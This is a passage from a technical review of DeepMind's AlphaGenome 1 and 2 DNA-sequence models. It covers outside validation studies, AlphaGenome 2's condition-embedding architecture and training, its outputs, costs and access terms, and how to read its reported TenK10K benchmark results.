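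| Model | All variants, auROC | All variants, auPRC | Active or repressive elements, auROC | Active or repressive elements, auPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.026 | 0.50 | 0.072 |
| Enformer and AlphaGenome 1 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.034 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.10 |
| ChromBPNet, trained on these neurons | 0.58 | 0.064 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| AlphaGenome 1's encoder, with training on the assay | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

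Without further training, AlphaGenome 1 performed only slightly better than guessing and about as well as Enformer. It did better where there was more activity to disturb, with an auROC among the significant elements of about 0.55 in the least active quarter and 0.72 in the most active.

ChromBPNet's auROC was no higher across all the variants, but its auPRC was nearly twice as high, so its top-scoring variants were more often true positives. Cell type probably explains part of this gap. For these results, Salomon and colleagues averaged the size of AlphaGenome 1's predicted changes over all its cell types and 11 kinds of output, which can hide an effect specific to neurons. Google DeepMind advises users that averaging across tracks dilutes the signal, according to *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026). Using only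 the most relevant tracks would have been a fairer test of the model.

The result in the last row is the most encouraging for AlphaGenome 1. Salomon and colleagues left its encoder unchanged, trained a new model on top of it with part of the assay data, and tested that model on the rest. The encoder evidently extracts much of the information needed to predict these effects, even though the standard outputs do not show it. But the extra training gave the model data on both neurons and reporter assays, and they say their comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

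*Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* describes a test in A549, a lung cell line included in AlphaGenome 1's training data. The researchers used STARR-seq, a reporter assay in which an active enhancer drives its own transcription. Only 29 of the 4,894 variants tested changed enhancer activity. The researchers ran AlphaGenome 1 on these 29 and on 137 others that lay in active sequences but had no effect.

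Based only on extreme scores for accessibility, histone marks and CAGE, AlphaGenome 1 flagged 9 of the 29 variants and predicted the right direction of effect for all nine. Its auROC was between 0.68 and 0.75, similar to the 0.73 of Malinois, a model built for reporter assays. The researchers think both models missed so many variants because the enhancers were weak and the effects small.

AlphaGenome 1's RNA-seq output was barely better than chance at identifying which enhancers had changed (auROC 0.52), and its typical predicted change was close to zero. Part of the mismatch may come from the assay, because STARR-seq measures the enhancer alone, whereas the RNA-seq score refers to the natural gene, which may have other enhancers that compensate.

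One of AlphaGenome 1's correct predictions was for rs6517156, a variant in an intron of *IFNAR2*, which encodes a receptor for the antiviral protein interferon. The variant caused the largest loss of activity in the experiment. AlphaGenome 1 predicted lower DNA accessibility and fewer marks of an active enhancer, and simulated mutations of the surrounding DNA letters suggested that the variant breaks a binding site for the protein p53. The variant is also an eQTL for *IFNAR2* in the lung, and earlier genetic studies had linked low *IFNAR2* expression to severe COVID-19.

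The same researchers tested 16 pairs of neighbouring variants. In nine pairs, the combined effect was roughly the sum of the two individual effects. In another pair, with variants six letters apart, the enhancer lost its activity only when both letters changed. Neither AlphaGenome 1 nor Malinois identified a motif that could explain the non-additive pairs. These pairs were too few to support a general conclusion, but Murphy and colleagues also list complex alleles, which combine several changes, as a weakness of the model.

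### Distance from the gene

*Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* found that the scale of AlphaGenome 1's expression scores changes with distance. The preprint uses saturation mutagenesis data on 20,549 variants in 15 promoters and enhancers. This method tests every possible single-letter change in an element with a reporter assay. For each element, the author divided the spread of the predicted effects by the spread of the measured ones, so a ratio of 1 means the two scales match. The table gives the ratios for six of the 15 elements.

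| Target gene | Distance from the gene's start (letters) | Predicted spread / measured spread | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* | 47 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| *TERT* | 65 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| *IRF6* | 9,947 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| *TCF7L2* | 48,297 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| *SORT1* | 122,967 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| *MYC* | 335,101 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The median ratio was 2.26 for elements within 500 letters of the gene's start and 0.10 for those at least 10,000 letters away. A score of 0.1 is therefore ordinary at the *HBB* promoter but extreme at the *SORT1* enhancer. When the author ranked all the variants together by the size of their scores, the auROC for finding those with measurable effects was only 0.56. Dividing each score by the typical spread at its element raised this to 0.59, but with only 15 elements, the gain could easily be due to chance.

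The preprint concludes that AlphaGenome 1 ranks variants well within an element and needs only local calibration, but this overstates how well it ranks variants in distant enhancers. At the five enhancers at least 10,000 letters away, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was between 0.02 and 0.19. Rescaling the predictions cannot fix the ranking because it does not change the order of variants within an element.

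The test also disadvantages the model in one respect, because a reporter assay places a distant enhancer right beside the reporter gene, while AlphaGenome 1 predicts the enhancer's effect across the natural distance, where a smaller effect is often correct. The author acknowledges that reporter activity may not match the effect on the natural gene. The scoring method adds another mismatch because it used the largest change across about 400 RNA-seq tracks instead of the change in a track from the cell line in the experiment.

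Other evidence does suggest that the predicted effects shrink too much with distance. *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* (Karollus, 2023) found that the models of the time mostly ignored distant enhancers. Avsec and colleagues concede that AlphaGenome 1 still underestimates the effects of the most distant ones, based on experiments on enhancers in their natural positions.

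Accessibility scores shrink much less with distance than RNA-seq scores do. Among 4,800 control variants around 12 genes, the spread of the RNA-seq scores fell about 25-fold from the promoter to 100,000 letters away, while the spread of the accessibility scores only halved. Accessibility scores are therefore better for judging whether a distant variant has changed an enhancer, though they do not identify the affected gene.

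Users had already asked Google DeepMind what score should count as harmful. A member of the AlphaGenome team replied on the community forum in September 2025, "We do not have a recommended cutoff", and added that calibration might differ between classes of variant and types of output. In June 2026 the company recalibrated the quantile scores, which rank a variant's effect against those of other variants, and in July it fixed a fault in how the scoring handled insertions and deletions. Older results that rely on either may differ if rerun today.

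The preprint's best-known example is C228T, a *TERT* promoter mutation that occurs in many cancers. It had the largest measured effect of 777 variants in glioblastoma cells. AlphaGenome 1 predicted the direction of the effect correctly but ranked the mutation 14th, which the author treats as a failure. A rank in the top 2% would still be good enough for many searches if the laboratory can test more than one candidate.

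The author entered this variant's position from an older version of the human reference genome, and that position is 115 letters off in the current version. AlphaGenome's interface returned a score without reporting an error, even though the reference letter did not match.

### Genome editing

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants*, edited the DNA of living cells to test variants in their natural position. They studied *RHD*, the gene that determines whether a person's blood is Rh-positive. They used AlphaGenome 1 to search for variants that should reduce the gene's expression, then made two single-letter changes near the start of *RHD* in K562 cells.

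AlphaGenome 1 correctly ranked the effects of two DNA edits 12 letters apart. It predicted a large drop in *RHD* RNA for one edit and a modest drop for the other. In cells, RHD protein on the surface fell clearly after the first edit and less after the second.

Two edits in one promoter are too few to show how often this happens. The editing tool also changed letters near the first target, so the larger effect may not come from the target letter alone. The paper's results section reports a marked fall in RNA after the second edit, but its discussion reports no meaningful change.

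*Functional motif detection via in silico ablation using AlphaGenome* compared the model's predictions after simulated removal of motifs for CEBPB, a transcription factor, with H3K27ac measurements from myeloma cells that lacked the protein. The predictions and measurements differed in places around the gene *TSC22D3*. One possible explanation is that neighbouring motifs work together, so removing one at a time misrepresents what each contributes. The researchers could not rule out model errors, because the simulated and real conditions did not fully match.

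The largest outside test may be one at the Wellcome Sanger Institute in Britain. Ben Lehner of the institute said in Science Media Centre Spain's *AlphaGenome, an AI tool from Google, predicts the impact of variations* (2026) that his colleagues had tested AlphaGenome 1 on over half a million new experiments. He said it performed "very well" but was "far from perfect", and gave no performance figures. Lehner has some research funding from Google DeepMind but did not work on the model. He considers the shortage of large, standardized datasets the main obstacle to better models.

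### What conditioning can and cannot fix

The failure in neurons is the closest of these to the problem that Gayoso and colleagues set out to solve with conditioning, since a ChromBPNet model trained on the same cells had about twice AlphaGenome's auPRC. Training on the right cell type helped ChromBPNet choose its top candidates, but its auROC across all the variants was only 0.58, so most of the difficulty remained.

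A condition embedding does not directly address the other main failures, which concern the link from sequence to expression. In Shen's test, the tissues for which AlphaGenome 1 predicted the wrong direction were ones it had trained on. Its weak response to distant enhancers is a problem of range.

It might still help indirectly. Enhancers differ more between cell types than promoters do, so a model trained to predict expression in hundreds of cell types may make more use of enhancers. Repeating Shen's test with AlphaGenome 2 would show whether predictions for individual people improve as well, but no outside group appears to have tried this yet.

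## How AlphaGenome 2 works

AlphaGenome 2 combines the two approaches tried in earlier single-cell models by taking a description of the cell as a second input and training partly on single-cell data. AlphaGenome 1 processes a DNA sequence once and derives its predictions for every tissue from the result, whereas AlphaGenome 2 processes the sequence separately for each condition (a tissue, cell line, cell type or cell state). According to *AlphaGenome 2 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language guide to the preprint and launch announcement, Google DeepMind made the change because thousands of parallel outputs spread the old network's capacity too thinly to capture small differences between related cell types.

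### From DNA to predictions

Suppose a researcher wants to know how motor neurons use the DNA around a particular gene. The request consists of a DNA sequence, a species (human or mouse) and a condition, in this case motor neurons. The sequence can be 16,384, 131,072, 524,288 or 1,048,576 letters long, and Google DeepMind's *FAQs* recommend the longest for accuracy. The prediction then takes three steps:

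1. The model looks up motor neurons in a table of known conditions and retrieves a list of 256 numbers, the condition embedding. It adds a similar list for the species.
2. The DNA passes through an encoder, a transformer and a decoder, as in AlphaGenome 1, but the condition embedding now adjusts the calculation in all three.
3. The output heads convert the result into predicted measurements.

By the time the calculation reaches the output heads, the internal description of the DNA is already specific to motor neurons.

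Most of the model's predictions are tracks, with one value per DNA letter, or one per 128 letters for histone marks and transcription factor binding. For single-cell gene expression, the model instead gives one number per gene, in counts per million (how many of every million RNA molecules counted come from that gene). This is probably because single-cell methods often record only one end of each molecule, which makes a track along the whole gene less useful. Contact maps give values for pairs of DNA stretches that may touch, and splice junction predictions give values for pairs of splice sites that the cell may join.

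Instead of a separate set of output weights for nearly every track, AlphaGenome 2 has a fixed set of channels that all conditions share, as Google DeepMind's *Model output metadata* explains. A channel is one variety of a measurement, such as ChIP-seq for the histone mark H3K27ac, and a track is one channel in one condition. For a simple channel, the gap between the predictions for conditions A and B, which was essentially (w_A − w_B) · hᵢ in AlphaGenome 1, becomes:

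w · (hᵢ,A − hᵢ,B)

Here w is the set of output weights, which both conditions now share, and h is the network's description of position i, which now depends on the condition. The network can therefore emphasize a motif in one cell type and ignore it in another, and a single description no longer has to contain the features relevant to every cell type.

Google DeepMind also replaced some smaller components, according to Park. AlphaGenome 1 used batch normalization, which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range using statistics pooled over many training examples. AlphaGenome 2 uses RMS and layer normalization, which calculate those statistics separately for each example. This probably suits a conditional model better, since pooled statistics would mix different cell types. In the part of the network that compares pairs of positions, rotary position encoding replaces a learned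 encoding of distance. Rotary encoding rotates the numbers for each position by an angle that depends on its location, so a comparison of two positions reflects the distance between them.

### How the condition changes the network

AlphaGenome 2 applies the condition through FiLM layers, as Corgi does. For each feature, meaning each number in the network's description of a position, a layer computes:

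new value = scale × old value + offset

The scale and offset depend on the condition but are the same at every position in the sequence. The condition therefore changes how much each kind of pattern matters wherever it occurs, but provides no information about which positions in the DNA are important.

The following example uses invented numbers. One feature responds to the motif of a transcription factor that heart muscle cells make but monocytes do not. The feature's value is 3.0 at a position with the motif and 0.2 at a position without it.

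| Condition | Scale | Offset | With the motif | Without the motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart muscle cell | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 × 3.0 + 0 = 2.7 | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0 = 0.18 |
| Monocyte | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 × 3.0 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.18 |

In the heart muscle cell, the two positions differ by 2.52, so the motif stands out. In the monocyte, they differ by only 0.28. The offset does not change this difference, but it can affect later layers because their output is not proportional to their input. For example, a layer that suppresses negative values would pass on the 0.18 and remove the −0.18.

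Park reproduces the code that computes the scale and offset. If c is the combined embedding of the condition and species, each FiLM layer calculates:

c′ = GELU(a × c + b)

scale = tanh(W₁c′ + d₁)

offset = W₂c′ + d₂

The network learns a, b, W₁, W₂, d₁ and d₂ during training. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. The function tanh limits the scale, but not the offset, to values between −1 and 1. Through the scale, a condition can therefore weaken a feature, remove it or reverse its sign, but cannot amplify it.

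At the start of training, W₁ and W₂ are almost zero, d₁ is 1 and d₂ is 0. For every condition, the scales are therefore about tanh(1), or 0.76, and the offsets are about zero. The network initially treats all cells alike, and training introduces differences between conditions where they improve the predictions.

### Where to add the condition

FiLM layers come directly after normalization in every transformer block and in every convolutional block of the encoder and decoder. In an ablation, Google DeepMind compared this design with versions that used the condition in only some parts of the network. Park reports that adding the condition only in the decoder or at the output heads gave almost no improvement over an unconditioned model with fixed outputs. Most of the gain came from conditioning the encoder and the transformer.

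One likely reason is that a decoder cannot recover information that earlier layers have lost. An encoder without cell-type information has to compress the DNA the same way for every cell type, and may discard a weak motif that matters in only a few. A transformer without cell-type information has to pass information from enhancers to genes the same way in every cell type, although different cells use different enhancers for the same gene.

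The result is consistent with scooby's small gain from conditioning only its decoder, though Corgi's results suggest that early conditioning also needs more training data to be effective.

### Training data

AlphaGenome 1 was trained only on bulk data. AlphaGenome 2 was also trained on 3,977 single-cell pseudobulk tracks, which Gayoso and colleagues took from 36 human and mouse studies. The tracks come from RNA-seq and ATAC-seq, and many of the studies used both. The new training data also include DNA methylation for 185 human conditions.

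The documentation lists more single-cell tracks, 5,759 for humans alone, because it lists the two DNA strands of each expression track separately. Counting both strands as one track gives 3,245 human tracks, so the other 732 of the 3,977 are presumably from mice.

Google DeepMind labelled the bulk and pseudobulk datasets with standard terms for tissues and cell types, then grouped all data with the same label into a reference condition. Some labels combine a tissue and a cell type, such as T cells from blood. If one study measured RNA in a cell type and another measured its open chromatin, both datasets help determine the same embedding. But a label may cover cells that differ, such as cells of one type from donors of different ages, and a shared embedding would tend to average over the difference.

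Single-cell data cover many more conditions than bulk data. According to Google DeepMind, 306 human conditions have bulk RNA-seq, while 1,943 have single-cell expression and 704 have single-cell accessibility. Only 221 have data on histone marks and only 181 on transcription factor binding, so the model has to infer these for most cell types.

Google DeepMind used a separate dataset of 107 million human cell profiles, the largest number in the preprint, to train the part of the model that interprets a user's own cells. Each profile records one cell's RNA. The profiles come from CELLxGENE, a public repository of single-cell data, and from the human studies already used for the pseudobulk tracks. The sequence network stayed fixed during this training, so it learned to read DNA from thousands of tracks rather than from the 107 million profiles.

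The DNA itself still comes from the human and mouse reference genomes, so the model has not learned from measured differences between people.

### The four stages of training

In pre-training, Google DeepMind trained eight models on the reference conditions, each starting from different random weights. The models simultaneously learn to process DNA sequences and to represent each condition as an embedding. The embeddings start without biological meaning. Two cell types end up with similar embeddings if similar scales and offsets help predict their measurements.

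**Condition refinement.** The team then froze each of the eight models except for its condition embeddings and FiLM layers, and continued training those. AlphaGenome 1 had no such stage. During pre-training, the embeddings have to adapt to a network that keeps changing. With the rest of the network fixed, training can concentrate on the differences between conditions, which is presumably why the team added this stage.

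In the distillation step, a single student model with the same architecture learned to match the average prediction of the eight refined models, its teachers, on randomly mutated DNA. AlphaGenome 1 was distilled the same way, but from 64 teachers. Using fewer may not reduce accuracy much, since distilling from even one teacher improved some of AlphaGenome 1's variant scores.

**Post-training.** The student could make predictions for any reference condition in the table, but not for other cell states. Google DeepMind froze the student and connected it to a cell encoder, which turns a cell's RNA measurements into an embedding.

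The cell encoder is half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Here the input is the expression of a cell's genes, and the compressed version is a list of 256 numbers. The list has to preserve the main differences between cells to allow a good reconstruction.

A small two-layer network, the adapter, converts the encoder's list of numbers into an embedding that can condition the frozen sequence model. Without it, the FiLM layers would respond almost at random, because the autoencoder learned from RNA without any DNA sequence and arranges cells differently from the sequence model. If the conversion works, a T cell from a new study gets an embedding close to the ones that already produce good predictions for T cells.

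### Using new cells as a condition

Researchers can use the cell encoder on their own data by submitting single-cell RNA measurements from up to 256 human cells. AlphaGenome 2 converts the measurements into a condition and makes its predictions for that cell state. This requires no fine-tuning or training set.

The choice of cells still matters. Someone with 5,000 cells of one type has to select a sample, and mixing several types in one request would presumably blur the context, as a bulk measurement does. The 256 cells also need not come from many donors. Researchers need many people to find eQTLs statistically, but here the cells only specify the context, and the model estimates a variant's effect from the DNA sequence.

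AlphaGenome 2 provides two outputs only when users supply their own cells: an embedding of 256 numbers for each cell and a "denoised" estimate of each gene's expression. The ordinary single-cell outputs imitate the results of particular laboratory methods, with separate tracks for different sequencing chemistries and for whole cells or isolated nuclei. The denoised output omits these distinctions and gives one value per gene on each DNA strand.

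Google DeepMind advises users to start with a reference condition if a suitable one exists. It also warns that the model may miss what is distinctive about cells that differ substantially from its training data. This problem may be worst for the cells researchers most want to study this way, such as those in rare diseases.

Another limit is that the model defines the cell by its RNA alone. Two cell states with almost the same RNA but different open chromatin will get almost the same embedding, and so almost the same predictions. EpiBERT could distinguish them because it takes accessibility as its second input.

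### Measured and imputed tracks

Because the output channels are shared, AlphaGenome 2 can combine any condition with any measurement from the same species. For example, the H3K27ac channel learns from cell types with H3K27ac measurements, and the model can then predict H3K27ac for a rare neuron that has only RNA and accessibility data. Corgi+ performed this task, called imputation, with extra inputs from the target cell.

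Imputed predictions are not equally reliable, so every track that the model returns has one of three labels:

- `observed` means that the training data included this measurement in this condition.
- `imputed_supported` means that they did not, but that they included another measurement from the same condition from which the model can infer it.
- `imputed_exploratory` means that Google DeepMind has not benchmarked the prediction and advises users to treat it as a hypothesis.

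A track labeled `observed` is still a prediction. The label means that the model was trained on a measurement of the reference sequence in that cell type. This is useful evidence that the model can predict the cell's normal state, but it doesn't mean that anyone has measured the effect of the user's variant there.

The overview of available conditions can also make the data look more complete than they are, because it lists only the best label among all the channels for each type of output. Transcription factor binding has 911 channels, most of them for different proteins. The 181 human conditions with any binding data have 1,709 measured tracks between them, or about nine each. The overview may therefore mark a cell type as `observed` for transcription factor binding when almost all the predictions for individual proteins are imputed. Users can tell whether a particular prediction is imputed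 only from the label on the track itself.

### Differences in outputs

AlphaGenome 2 has 15 output types, up from 11 in AlphaGenome 1. The table gives the number of human tracks with training measurements, as listed by Google DeepMind, and leaves out the two outputs that exist only for a user's own cells.

| Output type | AlphaGenome 1 tracks | AlphaGenome 2 tracks | AlphaGenome 2 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
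| RNA-seq (bulk) | 667 | 738 | 306 |
| Single-cell gene expression | none | 5,028 | 1,943 |
| CAGE | 546 | 550 | 268 |
| PRO-cap | 12 | none | none |
| DNase-seq | 305 | 385 | 330 |
| ATAC-seq (bulk) | 167 | 179 | 178 |
| Single-cell ATAC-seq | none | 731 | 704 |
| Histone ChIP-seq | 1,116 | 1,183 | 221 |
| Transcription factor ChIP-seq | 1,617 | 1,709 | 181 |
| DNA methylation | none | 190 | 185 |
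| Splice sites | 4 | 1,135 | 227 |
| Splice site usage | 734 | 560 | 227 |
| Splice junctions | 734 | 280 | 227 |
| Contact maps | 28 | 73 | 73 |

Methylation is the one new kind of measurement, with one channel for bulk data and another for single-cell data.

The bulk data grew too. Contact maps now cover 73 human conditions, up from 12 samples, which may help the model learn how DNA folding differs between cell types. The new version no longer predicts PRO-cap, but AlphaGenome 1 had it for only six samples, and CAGE provides similar information for far more tissues.

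AlphaGenome 2 predicts splice site probabilities separately for each condition. AlphaGenome 1 had only four tracks for the whole body, covering the two kinds of splice site on each strand, so it gave a site the same probability in the brain as in the liver. The lower track counts for splice site usage and junctions do not necessarily mean that AlphaGenome 2 had less data, because the documentation lists each junction track once for both strands, and Google DeepMind may have merged samples that share a label.

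Google DeepMind recommends scoring a variant's effect on splicing by combining the largest absolute scores for splice sites, site usage and junctions, after dividing the junction score by five. It also advises choosing conditions that have splicing measurements or full-length RNA-seq data. Many of the new single-cell conditions lack such data, so the wider choice of cell types helps less with splicing than with expression and accessibility.

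AlphaGenome 2 gives only raw variant scores. AlphaGenome 1 also gives quantile scores, which rank a variant's raw score against those of common variants. Google DeepMind's tutorial for AlphaGenome 1 shows why the ranking is useful. The A-to-C variant near *APOL4* has a raw expression score of 0.0077 for another gene, a pseudogene, in the right renal pelvis. This corresponds to a change of less than 1%, but it was in the top 1% of scores for common variants in that track. For the gene *RBFOX2* in neuronal stem cells, the same variant has a raw score of 0.0011 and a quantile score of only 0.65. (These figures are from before the recalibration of June 2026.)

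The quantile shows whether a score is unusual, and the raw score shows how large the predicted effect is, so both are useful. Without quantiles, it is hard to compare a methylation score with an expression score, or to tell whether a score is large for a particular cell type. Researchers can build their own baseline by scoring a set of common variants in the same condition, but this takes more computation.

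The interface still accepts a variant whose stated reference letter does not match the reference genome, so a mistake like the misplaced *TERT* mutation could happen again without an error message. The model also accepts DNA from other species, synthetic sequences and large rearrangements, but Google DeepMind has not benchmarked its predictions for them.

### Computing cost

AlphaGenome 1 can score a variant in every tissue with two runs of the network, one for each version of the sequence. AlphaGenome 2 needs two runs for each condition, so scoring one variant in 500 cell types takes 1,000 runs instead of two.

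Conditioning the encoder requires more computation because the condition enters in the earliest layers, so the model has to redo almost the whole calculation for each cell type. If the condition affected only the output heads, the model could process the DNA once and reuse most of the work for all 500 cell types. The ablation indicates that this design would have lost most of the benefit.

This makes a version of the AlphaGenome Atlas for individual cell types impractical for now. At one second per score, one GPU would take about 28,500 years to score every variant in Google DeepMind's Atlas in 100 conditions. Gayoso and colleagues instead scored nearly 7 million variants that are common or associated with traits.

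The online interface also has limits for outside users. Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome* advised in July 2026, before the new version, that the service suited analyses with thousands of predictions but probably not more than a million. A study of 10,000 variants is well within that range with AlphaGenome 1, but the same study in 100 cell types requires a million scores from AlphaGenome 2. The software can submit lists of variants and conditions together, which saves the user effort but does not remove the extra computation.

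Testing every letter in a stretch of DNA takes even more computation. The AlphaGenome 1 tutorial does this for 256 letters, which means 768 variants, and recommends shortening the surrounding sequence to save time. With AlphaGenome 2, users have to repeat the whole procedure for each cell type. Requesting gradients takes less computation because they estimate the influence of every letter in one calculation. They are available for inputs of 131,072 or 1,048,576 letters. However, a gradient measures the response to a very small change, so it can be inaccurate about the effect of replacing one letter with another.

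Google DeepMind recommends AlphaGenome 2 for new analyses, but still recommends AlphaGenome 1 for PRO-cap, reproducing published results and scoring a variant in all tissues at once. Researchers could also use AlphaGenome 1 to narrow down the tissues, then AlphaGenome 2 to examine the cell types within them. However, the first step might discard a variant that acts only in a rare cell type, because AlphaGenome 1 learned from averages over whole tissues.

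### Access and terms

Academic researchers can use AlphaGenome 2 for free through Google DeepMind's online interface. The terms limit the interface to non-commercial research and forbid using its output to train machine learning models or make clinical decisions.

The two versions differ most in what researchers can download. AlphaGenome 1's weights are available for non-commercial use, but Toolome's directory entry *AlphaGenome 2*, last checked on 17 November 2026, lists the new model's weights as unreleased. Only the client software, which sends requests to Google DeepMind's servers, has an open-source licence.

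Without the weights, outside groups cannot fine-tune AlphaGenome 2 or build a new model on its encoder, as Salomon and colleagues did with AlphaGenome 1. They also have to send their variants and cell data to Google DeepMind, and privacy rules may forbid this for some patient data.

Park describes commercial access as a private preview. Google DeepMind directs companies to Google Cloud, where it offers AlphaGenome through the Model Garden catalogue, but does not specify which version they will get. Toolome could not confirm the commercial terms and advises asking Google DeepMind before using the model in a product.

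Google DeepMind plans to release the code and weights after a journal publishes the paper, according to Park. It did the same with AlphaGenome 1. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by the time Google DeepMind released that model, on 28 January 2026, more than 3,000 scientists had used the interface, which was handling about a million requests a day. The *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* bar even research done on behalf of companies, but let users publish modified versions of the weights under the same conditions. Similar terms for AlphaGenome 2 would allow academic groups to fine-tune it and share the results.

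## The benchmark results DeepMind reported for AlphaGenome 2

Google DeepMind's main evidence for AlphaGenome 2 is a test on TenK10K, a large study of how genetic differences affect gene expression in immune cells. According to *AlphaGenome 2 출시*, AlphaGenome 2 found 30% of the putatively causal variants at 90% precision, compared with 16% for a version of AlphaGenome 1 fine-tuned on single-cell data. In a related test of the direction of effect, the figures were 43% and 23%, respectively. Gayoso and colleagues claim that AlphaGenome 2 also beat older models in their other tests, but the press coverage gives no scores for these.

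### The TenK10K dataset

Cuomo, Spenceley and colleagues (2026), in *Rare and common genetic variants shape single-cell immune gene expression*, describe the first phase of TenK10K. They sequenced the whole genomes of 1,925 people and measured RNA in more than 5 million of their blood cells, covering 28 immune cell types. OneK1K, previously the largest study of this kind, had 982 people and 14 cell types. TenK10K includes more people and distinguishes cell types more finely, but both studies average roughly 90 cells per person for each cell type.

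The researchers tested 21,404 genes and found putative common regulatory variants for 83% of them. They detected a genetic effect on nearly three times as many genes as OneK1K did. Part of the increase comes from their statistical method, which models single cells directly instead of using pseudobulks.

About half of the effects appeared in only one or a few cell types, so a model that made the same prediction for every immune cell type would often be wrong. This makes TenK10K a good test of cell-type specificity. The true share of specific effects may be lower, though, because rare cell types contribute few cells, and the study can miss an effect in them that it detects in a common type.

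### Recall at 90% precision

To turn an eQTL study into a test, researchers usually take variants with a high PIP as the putatively causal group and variants near the same genes with a very low PIP as controls. In the equivalent GTEx test for AlphaGenome 1, Google DeepMind also matched the groups by distance from the gene. The TenK10K test is probably similar, but the press reports omit the PIP thresholds and the number of controls.

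The table below applies the reported percentages to 1,000 causal variants. At 90% precision, there is one false alarm for every nine causal variants found.

| | AlphaGenome 2 | AlphaGenome 1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Causal variants found | 300 | 160 |
| False alarms | about 33 | about 18 |
| All variants flagged | about 333 | about 178 |
| Causal variants missed | 700 | 840 |

AlphaGenome 2 finds 140 more causal variants, with about 16 more false positives. This is a large improvement, but the model still misses 70% of the causal variants, so a low score is weak evidence that a variant does nothing.

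Some reports leave out the precision. Newzroom dot Africa's *DeepMind says new AlphaGenome 2 predicts how single-letter DNA changes matter* (2026) reports only that AlphaGenome 2 identifies nearly twice as many causal variants, 30% against 16%. These percentages mean little without the precision, because a model could reach 100% recall by flagging every variant.

Recall at 90% precision also describes only the top of each model's ranking. Two models can differ greatly there but much less further down, where most of the causal variants are. A researcher who can test many candidates in the laboratory might accept 50% precision, and AlphaGenome 2's advantage at that threshold could be larger or smaller than at 90%.

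### From the benchmark to a real locus

A precision of 90% in a benchmark does not mean that a flagged variant in a patient or a GWAS region has a 90% chance of being causal. Precision depends on how many non-causal variants the model has to reject for each causal one. Let R be the recall, F the share of non-causal variants that the model flags, and N the number of non-causal variants per causal one. Then

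precision = R / (R + F × N)

Suppose the benchmark had N₀ controls for each causal variant. A precision of 90% there implies that F = R / (9 × N₀). Substituting this into the formula for another setting gives

precision = 9 / (9 + N / N₀)

If the new setting has the same ratio of non-causal to causal variants as the benchmark, the precision is still 90%. If the ratio is higher, the precision falls. The table shows the result for two invented benchmark designs, one with a single control per causal variant and the other with nine.

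| Setting | Non-causal variants per causal one | Precision if N₀ = 1 | Precision if N₀ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven candidates, one causal | 6 | 60% | 93% |
| Credible set of 22, one causal | 21 | 30% | 79% |
| Credible set of 53, one causal | 52 | 15% | 61% |
| Screen with 29 active variants among 4,894 | 168 | 5% | 33% |

The credible set sizes of 22 and 53 are the averages for the African American and Caribbean Hispanic participants in the eQTL study by Sun and colleagues. The last row uses the proportions from the reporter assay in lung cells, which measured a different kind of effect but shows how rare active variants can be when researchers screen thousands of candidates.

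The recall R cancels out of the final formula, so both models would lose precision equally. AlphaGenome 2 would still find almost twice as many causal variants as the fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 at the same precision, but that precision would be below 90%. Users can raise the threshold to regain precision, but they will find fewer causal variants.

The calculation assumes that the non-causal variants at a real locus are as easy to reject as the benchmark's controls, but they may be harder. For example, if the controls came from all over the genome, many would lie in inactive DNA, whereas several candidates at a disease locus may sit in the same active enhancer.

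With AlphaGenome 1, a single threshold for the whole genome also selects mostly variants near promoters, because the model's expression scores shrink as the variant gets further from the gene. If AlphaGenome 2 has kept some of this tendency, its recall will be below 30% for variants in distant enhancers and higher for variants near promoters.

Researchers studying one locus often don't need a threshold, because they can rank the candidate variants and test the top few. It would be more useful for them to know how often the causal variant ranks first or second in its credible set.

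### The direction of effect

The second result, 43% against 23%, is harder to interpret. Newzroom dot Africa describes it as the share of "directional gene effects" identified. *AI能从DNA锁定致病细胞了！谷歌AlphaGenome 2帮助糖尿病癌症寻找新药靶点* (文婷, 2026) describes it as the ability to judge whether a variant raises or lowers gene activity. *Google DeepMind представила модель для предсказания эффектов вариантов генов AlphaGenome 2* (Лищук, 2026) refers to "direct" gene effects, which seems to be a mistranslation of "directional".

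The measure must leave out, or count as failures, the variants for which the model makes no confident prediction. If the figures were ordinary accuracy, a score of 43% would be worse than guessing, because there are only two directions and a random guess would be right about 50% of the time.

The TenK10K test most likely used the same definition as AlphaGenome 1's 41% on GTEx, which is the share of eQTLs for which the model gives a direction when 90% of the predicted directions are right. If so, AlphaGenome 2 would give a direction for 430 of 1,000 eQTLs and be right about 387 of them. The fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 would give a direction for 230 and be right about 207.

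The metric could also be the share of all eQTLs for which the model predicts the right direction with an effect above some minimum size. Scooby's developers apparently calculated their figure of 23% on GTEx this way. In that case, AlphaGenome 2 would predict the right direction for 430 of the 1,000 eQTLs. Under either definition, more than half of the eQTLs have no usable prediction of direction.

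AlphaGenome 2 reached 43% on TenK10K, a single-cell test, compared with 23% for the fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1. This test is evidently harder than GTEx, which measures whole tissues, so comparing the 43% with the 41% on GTEx would understate the improvement.

AlphaGenome 2 could identify both the causal variant and its direction in considerably more than 13% of cases, the figure given by multiplying 30% by 43%. That calculation assumes the two results are independent, but variants with large predicted effects tend to do well on both tests, so the successes probably overlap.

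### Tracks and differences between cell types

Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 distinguishes cell types substantially better than models without conditioning or with conditioning only in later layers. Лищук gives the example of gene expression changing as a stem cell matures into a particular cell type.

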